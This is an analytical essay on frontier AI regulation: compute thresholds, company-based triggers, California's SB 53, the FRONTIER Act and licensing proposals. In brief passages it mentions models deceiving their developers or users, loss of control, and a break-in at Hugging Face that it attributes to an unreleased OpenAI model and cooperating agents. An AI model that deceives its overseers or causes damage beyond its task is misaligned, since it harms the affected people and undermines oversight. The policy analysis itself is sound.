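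The third problem is inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers. A user can get better results by letting the model reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. It says a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because such gains tend to level off until researchers find a way past the plateau. But it also reproduces a result in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. Tools can also improve a model without further training. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to other software.

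A legislator can't fix this by adding inference to the total. Training happens once, but two customers can use the same model with very different amounts of inference, so the threshold would have to apply to each use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed how existing regimes treat inference and found that none imposes duties based on it. The survey was small, covering the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and a non-statutory British code, but not the American state laws. Developers whose models cross the EU threshold must still report serious incidents after release, but there is a gap for models that stay below the threshold in training and gain abilities later.

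Ansari also rated twenty ways of governing inference, such as monitoring use and verifying which model a provider is running. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. None would be adequate against a technically capable state that controlled the servers, and those that depend on a cloud provider stop being effective when people run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The supply of inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

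The more a model's ability comes from sources left out of the official count of training compute, the more easily a developer can deliberately stay below a threshold.

### Capable models below the EU line

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, noticed early on that small models were overtaking large ones. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she pointed out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. Over two years, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39% to about 77%. These comparisons are suggestive, but they concern model size rather than training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text.

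Epoch AI now publishes estimates that allow a more direct comparison. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and it also lists training compute for some models.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
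| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 and used about a quarter of the training compute. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart. GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and Kimi is below it, so the threshold puts them in the wrong order. Kimi also matches GPT-5, within the margin of error, with perhaps an eleventh of the compute.

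Grok 4's compute total is a rough guess, and Epoch thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Developers with less compute may tune their models for benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. Epoch's totals also omit synthetic data, so Kimi's figure under EU rules could be higher, although it would have to rise by more than 70% to reach the threshold. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs, and if they did, some of the compute behind their models is counted in Anthropic's total. But these doubts are too small to reverse the comparison between GPT-4 and Kimi. Both Chinese models in the table are open-weight, so nobody can withdraw them if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

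### From capability to risk

The claim that capable models are more dangerous also has problems. Hooker describes two hypothetical models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them identically. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a real example. According to OpenAI, its usual commercial safeguards would have changed the outcome, and those safeguards add very little to a count of operations.

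Greater capability can also lower some risks. Heim and Koessler note that better models tend to make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, and that defenders can use them too, for instance in cybersecurity. They found no data on whether these benefits outweigh the added danger. In hacking, the link between capability and danger does look fairly direct, at least for what an attacker could attempt. A model can't do the damage of a network attack, whoever is using it, until it can complete one, as Claude Mythos Preview did in simulation.

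Hooker also objects that large models trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations already tend to produce toxic text or leak personal data. That is true, but it only counts against thresholds if there are no other AI rules. Heim and Koessler would deal with privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models, and with discrimination through rules on how people use AI. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

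Hooker's complaint about the numbers themselves is harder to answer. Neither the EU nor the American government justified choosing its threshold (10²⁵ and 10²⁶, respectively) over a higher or lower one. To do so, they would need to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Researchers can predict coding performance fairly well, since it has followed a regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Other abilities change much more erratically with scale, and many published curves are based on fewer than 100 models.

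Training compute tracks danger worst in narrow biological models. Tools that predict protein structure, for example, generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data. General thresholds therefore miss them, as they miss the drug-design tool MegaSyn. Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but one model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, partly because so many laboratories could afford to cross it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests separate criteria for particular risks, since a system trained on certain kinds of data can be dangerous in one field even if it scores poorly on general tests.

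### Does the filter still work?

Put together, these links are too loose to sort models. Compute tracks risk only by way of loss and capability, and in a simple linear chain the correlations multiply. If each of the three were 0.8, which would be strong, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. (The 0.8 is for illustration. Nobody has good enough data to measure the last link.)

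Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this criticism. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identified real difficulties but misjudged the purpose of a first filter, whose mistakes are acceptable if a capability test follows it.

Testing the models that cross a compute threshold corrects only one kind of mistake. If a harmless model crosses it, the test will show that the model is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. But a dangerous model below the threshold does not trigger a test. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about such models, or at least about capable models that the EU's presumption does not cover. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but someone has to notice it first.

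Governments can also update the threshold, but they would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. A threshold that marks a fixed level of ability should fall as efficiency improves, while one that marks the most advanced models should rise, because the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth continues and efficiency improves threefold a year, two thresholds that start at the same level should be 225 times apart after two years, with the first at a ninth of its original level and the second at 25 times. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, but dangers that don't depend on how advanced other models are are a reason to lower it.

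Lowering the threshold would also impose duties on many more small developers. To cover DeepSeek-V3.2, the EU would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, renting chips for a training run of that size cost less than $3 million. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above even the current threshold will grow faster each year.

Reviews may also be too infrequent. Heim and Koessler recommended one at least every couple of months, but California requires only one a year. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, as the EU's poverty line does by staying at 60% of median income, and that is based on more than compute. Automatic adjustment would help with the delay, but the Epoch and DeepMind writers point out that adjusting the threshold would be enough only if pre-training had simply become more efficient. The sources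 of models' abilities have also changed, and researchers don't yet know how they interact.

The best-supported reason to think training compute still tracks danger is that new abilities appear first in the largest training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, defended thresholds mainly on the grounds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is still largely true. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that compute remains the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that distillation and copied methods probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, where the leading developers have far more compute, and that Chinese models have been an average of seven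 months behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

So a threshold can still give a regulator an early look at abilities that others will soon have, but the warning is short. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and reached a similar score with training compute below the EU threshold. A few months is enough time to test a model and tell software companies which flaws to fix, but probably not enough to pass a law.

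The pattern also fits companies better than individual models. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used several times as much training compute as GPT-5, and that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 still scored lower than GPT-5. The leading developers have the most compute overall, including for experiments, but their best model isn't necessarily the one trained with the most compute. Outsiders can't check this for the newest models, because Epoch's table gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

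## Covering the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation places duties on a developer because of its size or activity, whatever the properties of any one model. A law can take this approach if it is easier to identify the leading companies than to tell which of their models are dangerous. Model-based rules, such as the EU's, apply based on the model itself, and use-based rules apply based on how it is used.

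*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for covering companies. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House's science office after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their proposal concerns only the most advanced general-purpose systems, which they think five to ten American firms produce. They would keep some model-based and use-based rules but rely on them less.

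### Why models and uses make poor triggers

The main example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations roughly described the generation of models after GPT-4, which many people expected to be much larger. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI instead released o1, whose gains came largely from reasoning training, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

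A law that counts training compute also has to define training. Legislators must decide whether repeated calculations count twice when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether every conversation adds to the total of a model that goes on learning after release. They must also decide whether the law covers a model trained below the threshold if it uses a more efficient design discovered by a model above it. Legislators can answer all of these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and developers can use any precise answer to stay just below the threshold.

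The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of a run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that this could let developers hide substantial parts of their work from regulators.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law covered models for a dangerous behaviour, such as persistently deceiving their developer, developers would have a reason not to look for it. A developer would take on new duties only if it investigated and found the behaviour. This is probably their best argument against model triggers, since better tests wouldn't remove the incentive. A law could make testing compulsory, but it would then need some other trigger to determine who has to test.

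Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from using them together. The Hugging Face break-in, a year after the paper, fits this argument because a count of training operations would reveal neither the cooperation between agents nor the missed warnings inside OpenAI.

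Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against use-based rules because users often can't do anything about the problem. If a model acquires a tendency during training to deceive people, a hospital or shop that uses it will probably not detect this, and may itself be deceived. They also argue that use-based rules require paperwork from far more companies. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a company might have had to write an assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

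The first argument is more convincing. HB 1709 was unusually broad, so its faults are weak evidence against a narrower approach, such as the White House's plan to have existing agencies apply existing law.

### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research aimed at broadly capable models would count. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

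Proponents of a spending trigger expect it to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. Legislators without technical training can also understand it more easily. A high enough spending threshold exempts start-ups and leaves a regulator with few companies to watch. Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before the company has trained a model.

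The choice of trigger does not determine what a covered company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of duties without endorsing any of them. The lightest would require a company to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter regime might require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in outside auditors before making its riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

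Their most useful suggestion concerns when developers report. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", even though developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. Under a company rule, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

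A law can also impose company-wide duties that are triggered by a model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 does roughly this. A model's training compute triggers the law, but the framework that large developers must publish also covers internal governance and security against theft by insiders, according to the enacted text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

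### Five triggers compared

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorted the possible thresholds into four kinds, each with a precedent in other fields:

- **Developer-level** thresholds use a property of the company, such as its number of employees. American workplace-safety rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records.
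- **Cost-level** thresholds use what went into a model, such as compute or money. The nearest precedent they give is a clean-air rule that requires permits for plants emitting more than a set tonnage.
- **Model-level** thresholds use test results. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured in a laboratory.
- **Impact-level** thresholds use the effect on the public, usually the number of users, as the EU does for large online platforms.

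They recommend starting with the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit a law against misuse, and the number of users suits a law about society-wide disruption. A legislature should then consider when each measure can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because an earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few complied.

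Research spending doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it is a cost of a company's whole programme, not of one model. The California report advises against generic company thresholds, partly because they would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending avoids that problem. But the report also objects that small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models, and this objection applies to spending thresholds too.

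| Trigger | When the figure is known | Measuring and checking it | Ways to game it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Good methods, but disputes over what to count | Leave out some runs; copy a larger model's outputs | Misses efficient models |
| Capability benchmarks | After training | Outsiders can repeat tests if they have access; little agreement on which tests to trust | Avoid testing; train the model to score badly | Misses dangers the tests don't cover |
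| Company revenue | After the year ends | Ordinary accounts | Move sales to another company | Misses laboratories that live on investors' money |
| AI research spending | From the budget, before the year starts | Accounts, once someone has separated AI research from other costs | Spread or relabel the spending | Misses capable developers that spend little |
| Number of users | After release | Easy for an app, very hard for open-weight models | Sell through intermediaries | Misses unreleased models |

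The advantage of compute is smaller in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's order and Britain's voluntary scheme all lacked an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

A capability trigger could be relative, so that it rises as the best systems improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, but it notes that regulators more commonly use compute, revenue or spending.

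### Four companies

These errors are easier to see with examples. All four companies below are invented:

- The rich company earns $50 billion a year and spends $10 billion on AI research. It has many models and thousands of business customers for each. It trained the largest with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- The low-revenue laboratory earns $20 million from a few hundred customers and spends $300 million of its investors' money. Its only model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and scores close to the best.
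- The adapter earns $100 million from 20,000 business customers. It took an open-weight model that another company had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and added 1% more training. The result is about six months behind the best models.
- The in-house company earns $2 billion from its older models and spends $3 billion on research. It trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and only its own staff use it.

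The table shows whether each trigger, used alone, would cover the company's best model. The user threshold is 10,000 registered business users, which the European Commission can already consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

| Trigger | Rich company | Low-revenue laboratory | Adapter | In-house company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Yes, but not its smaller models | No | Only if the law counts the original training | Yes |
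| Within a year of the best on tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the company can run the tests |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | Yes, because of its older models |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes, with all its other models | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10,000 business users | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the capability trigger covers all four, but it also depends most on somebody choosing to test. A spending trigger works well for the in-house company, because a regulator doesn't need to see the model or wait for its release. This matters in practice, since an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But a spending trigger misses the laboratory and the adapter, as do revenue triggers and most versions of the compute trigger, although the EU's lower compute threshold would cover this laboratory.

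### Objections to covering companies

Low-revenue laboratories are the most serious problem for entity-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, but reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own, which somebody must investigate first. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had a particular dangerous ability, a second company-based regime could cover them. If the ability spread more widely, governments might limit who can possess or use such models, which would seriously reduce personal liberty, or spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they have no very good answer.

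Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on regulators having time. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5's score within six months, so what a regulator learns from the largest companies may soon apply to companies the law doesn't cover.

A developer might also avoid a spending threshold through creative accounting, such as dividing its research among several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the law has long dealt with such tactics. Courts can treat a shell company and its owner as one, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. Evasion would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier. SB 53 already adds the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) to the developer's own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bipartisan bill that would require independent audits, would likewise include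 affiliates' AI development spending, however the company books it.

These rules handle subsidiaries better than shared costs. The same data centre can train models and answer customers' questions, so someone must decide how much of its cost counts as research. A cloud company might also supply a laboratory with cheap chips without controlling it, which would make the laboratory's spending look smaller than it is. With a threshold in the billions, though, a moderate error would rarely change whether the rules cover the largest developers.

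Company rules are weakest once a model has left the company. If a developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief takes them, the developer's duties don't pass to whoever holds the copies. A regulator could act before publication, for instance by treating it as one of the major decisions that a covered company must disclose. Once the weights are out, only a rule about modified models or their uses would apply to someone who adapts the model.

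SB 53's wording leaves it unclear how the act treats a company that customises somebody else's model. *More on SB 53*, a critique written before the bill passed, interprets it as imposing no duties on such a company. A reader replied that the bill's count of compute includes the original training run. The critique's interpretation seems more natural, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used".

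### Why recent laws use two tests

An early version of SB 53 covered every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited the California report's doubts about relying on compute alone and amended the bill to add a second test of $100 million in annual revenue. The figure came from a transparency proposal by Anthropic and was meant to spare small start-ups. According to a later committee analysis, the figure rose to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

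The revenue test doesn't resolve the report's main doubt, because if compute misses some dangerous models, a second test that a developer must also meet can only shrink the group covered. *More on SB 53* similarly argues that a model is no safer for having been trained by a company with little revenue, and warns that a sharp revenue line can discourage firms from growing past it. The legislature seems to have known that it was compromising. Its findings say that the act should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that those companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that need another law.

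The combination makes more sense as a way to limit the cost of compliance. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, most of them banks, retailers and others that will never train a frontier model. The compute test excludes those, and the revenue test spares AI developers that might struggle to afford the heavier duties. Very few companies meet both tests. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue threshold was still $100 million, identified only two.

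Under SB 53, the low-revenue laboratory would have no duties as a frontier developer. It would take on the basic duties if it trained its next model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The in-house company would have the heavier duties, which include sending the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Congress has moved closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which paired a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, keeps the compute test but starts its heavier duties at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years. A laboratory with wealthy investors and few customers would therefore be much more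 likely to qualify. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise these figures but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover developers with smaller budgets if they turned out to be dangerous.

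## Licensing as permission in advance

The American state laws mostly require covered developers to publish and report, and leave them free to train and release what they like. Licensing removes that freedom by requiring a company to have a regulator's permission before it carries on an activity. The regulator can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later.

### What counts as a licence

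People often use "licensing" for weaker tools too. The easiest way to distinguish licensing from these tools is to ask what a developer may do while waiting for the regulator to reply.

| Tool | What the developer does | What the regulator decides | Before the regulator replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Puts its details on an official list | Only whether the entry is complete | Usually free to go ahead |
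| Notification | Reports an event, such as crossing a compute threshold | Nothing at that point | Free to go ahead |
| Certification | Shows a qualified body that it meets a written standard | Nothing, unless the law makes the certificate compulsory | Free to go ahead without the certificate |
| Product approval | Submits evidence about one product | Whether that product may go on sale | Must wait |
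| Licence | Shows that it is fit to carry on an activity | Whether it may do so, and on what conditions | Must wait |

Under the EU's notification rule, developers must tell the Commission about models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act mostly works the same way. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", although it also includes an emergency power. Officials with an emergency power have to find the danger and act in time, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to make its case first and bears any delay.

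*AI Regulation*, a legal study hosted at Stanford, treats registration and licensing as separate tools with different weaknesses. Registration may rely on criteria that don't track risk, and high volume and evasion can make it hard to run. Licensing is also hard to enforce, and it requires setting a standard for a model without knowing what people will use it for.

### Training, release and operation

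A licence also has to name the activity that needs permission. A developer would need a licence to train before starting a large training run. This licence could cover models that the developer never releases, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But no model exists to test at that stage, so the regulator would have to judge the training plan, the security of the data centre and the results from the developer's previous model.

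A licence to release a model is a form of product approval. The regulator can test the model itself, but by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. Developers also update their models constantly, so the law has to specify which updates need new permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out the same difficulty with reports on each "new" model.

A licence to operate belongs to the company, as a charter belongs to a bank. The regulator examines the company's security, staff and testing procedures before the company starts work, and supervises it afterwards. This copes better with frequent updates. Its weakness is that the main sanction, withdrawing the licence, is very severe. A regulator would probably hesitate to use it against a developer with thousands of business customers, because their software would stop working too.

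### From Altman's agency to Amodei's

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. OpenAI has since moved to a milder position. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would not be able to block a release.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the fullest early case for government control. Its 24 contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as universities and think tanks. The case rested on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly beyond their developer's control. Since nobody knows beforehand which models will be dangerous,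 the paper argued that the rules should cover any that could be. As a first way to identify them, it suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden's executive order used later that year.

The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It argues that self-regulation will probably not be enough, and offers two options without choosing between them. Governments could give a supervisor power to punish developers that break safety standards, or they could license the release of frontier models and "potentially" their development. A risk assessment could also lead a developer to release a model with extra safeguards, rather than simply release or withhold it.

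Anthropic came to the idea later. In 2025 it supported only transparency laws, because it thought rules written before the risks were understood would miss the most important ones. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview changed this, and that governments should now treat frontier models as they treat aircraft. A qualified third party would test each covered model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks in these areas, the government could "block or deter" its release.

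That wording leaves open whether a developer must wait for approval or may proceed unless refused. Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident in some parts of its framework than others, and the proposal has changed twice since June.

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

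On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went much further and proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises all five. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and the authorities could stop either activity.

| Version | What the government could stop | Who decides | Grounds |
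|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 essay | Release | The government, after third-party tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| October 2026 draft bill | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| November 2026 principles | Training, internal use or release | The authorities, under set procedures | Risk that society cannot accept, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |

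The October version is a court order, not a licence, and the government can win it only with evidence that the threat is imminent. The November version is closer to a licence, especially in its waiting period. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and could then go ahead unless the regulator extended the wait.

Some critics want to go further than licensing and ban the most powerful systems. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, said "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes legislation more likely, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House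 may respond coldly.

### Harm that nobody can repair afterwards

The argument for requiring permission before release depends on four premises, all of which must hold: some harms cannot be undone or compensated, testers can detect the danger before release, a regulator can judge the testers' findings, and the delay prevents more harm than it causes.

The usual alternative to permission is liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes and is careful because it expects to pay. This works badly if the victims are dead, if the damage is larger than the company's assets, or if nobody can trace the damage to the company. Amodei would keep liability alongside the permission requirement, so that a developer that followed the rules but took too little care would still have to pay.

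Some of his four dangers fit the first premise better than others. Biology fits best, because a pandemic could kill huge numbers of people and, as Amodei notes, attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. Many cyberattacks do damage that companies can repair or insure against. The financial half of the October threshold, $1 billion of damage, fits worst, because a rich company could pay that many times over. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

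A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can also withdraw a model after it starts causing harm, which limits slow harms but not sudden ones.

### Detecting the danger in time

Tests can find some dangers before release. For example, the AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview would have given a regulator specific evidence to consider.

The first of the three problems that Anderljung and colleagues cite in arguing for regulation is that dangerous abilities can go undetected, both during development and after release. This problem also makes licensing less reliable, because if testers miss an ability, the regulator may approve a dangerous model, and its customers may then trust it more than they should. The paper proposes repeating the assessment after release whenever new information or new ways of enhancing the model appear. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*,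 a think tank's case for compulsory vetting, also recommends continuing evaluation after release. This is sensible, but it makes approval before release only the first step in a longer process of supervision.

A release gate would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was running the kind of test that a regulator would want to see. The second premise holds reasonably well for abilities that testers already know to look for, but much less well for tendencies that a model shows only in unusual conditions, which are part of the worry about loss of control.

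### Why drug approval fits AI poorly

A regulator needs a standard to judge the results, and supporters of licensing have often pointed to the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a required minimum of experiments on a product and the government's permission depends on the results. They think a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

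One reason is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance at a stated dose for a stated condition, so the FDA can weigh its benefits and risks for patients with that condition. A frontier model changes with each update, the tools attached to it and the instructions a customer gives it. Several companies may also contribute to the final system, so it isn't clear which of them should apply for approval.

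Some harms from AI are also harder to predict than the side effects of a drug. Before a drug trial starts, researchers usually know what kinds of side effects to look for, and they can estimate how common each one is from the number of patients affected. For some AI risks, nobody can list the possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities, and a larger trial doesn't solve that problem.

Harm from an AI model can also spread to people who never used it. A drug trial on a few thousand volunteers is informative because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. A small controlled trial of a model may provide little evidence of what happens when millions of copies interact with each other and with the rest of the internet.

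Carpenter and Ezell think governments could remove some of the obstacles to approval by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better evaluation methods. The FDA itself acquired its powers in stages over several decades. On this view, reporting and audits are partly a way to learn what a later approval standard should require.

Amodei's proposal deals with some of these difficulties by having the tester decide only whether a model poses a severe risk in one of four areas, not whether it is good on balance. He also admits that fixed lists of requirements have gone wrong in Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort and some of the largest risks were never listed. A company can revise such a policy quickly, but a regulator bound by statute may not be able to.

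Officials may also judge the company instead of the model. The Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts when, in June 2026, it used export controls to make the company suspend two models for nearly three weeks. This may be why the October draft gives the final decision to a court. Amodei's essay also asks for protection against political favouritism, but a regulator that can stop a release will always have some room to play favourites.

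### What delay costs

The fourth premise is a comparison, and a formula makes it clearer what the answer depends on. Let p be the chance that an unreviewed model causes a particular harm, d the chance that a review would detect the danger and prevent it, and H the size of the harm. Let T be the length of the review in months and L the cost of each month's delay. The review is worth having if:

p × d × H > T × L

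If p is 1%, d is 50%, and a two-month review costs society $1 billion a month in lost benefits, the harm would have to exceed $400 billion to justify the review. If the tests detect only a quarter of real dangers, it would have to exceed $800 billion. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out safe models that the regulator wrongly blocks. But they suggest that a general licensing requirement makes sense for rare catastrophes and not for harms near the $1 billion in Anthropic's draft bill. A faster review also helps as much as a more accurate one, since halving the review time T reduces the required harm as much as doubling the detection rate d.

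David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objects to the delay licensing would cause. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. He says that the FDA and the aviation agency take years to approve new products, and that a similar wait for AI would let China win the race.

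He is right that AI developers could not wait that long. Amodei himself complains about the seven to eight years a new drug takes, and wants faster approval for medicines discovered with AI. According to WPXI, he also calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But nobody is proposing a review of several years, and the queue might be short. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 40 new models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027. If each review took two months, about seven would be under review at once, and fewer if the law exempted small companies.

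Delays don't necessarily add up either. If only release needs permission, a developer can train its next model while it waits, so after ten models it is still only two months behind schedule. Requiring permission to train a model, or to use a new one for research, delays development more because the next step can't begin until permission is granted. For a developer that produces two major generations a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up four to six months of every year, although work with older models could continue. Amodei intends the waiting period as a speed limit, so this slowdown is part of its purpose.

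### Would licences stop the dangerous developers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject licensing altogether in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), which appeared a few weeks after Altman's testimony. They argue that it isn't feasible because the methods are widely known and the cost of training keeps falling, so a regulator would have to police a growing number of developers, including some in countries that don't cooperate. They also argue that it wouldn't be effective because it would leave society relying on a few licensed companies. If thousands of products run on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product that runs on it.

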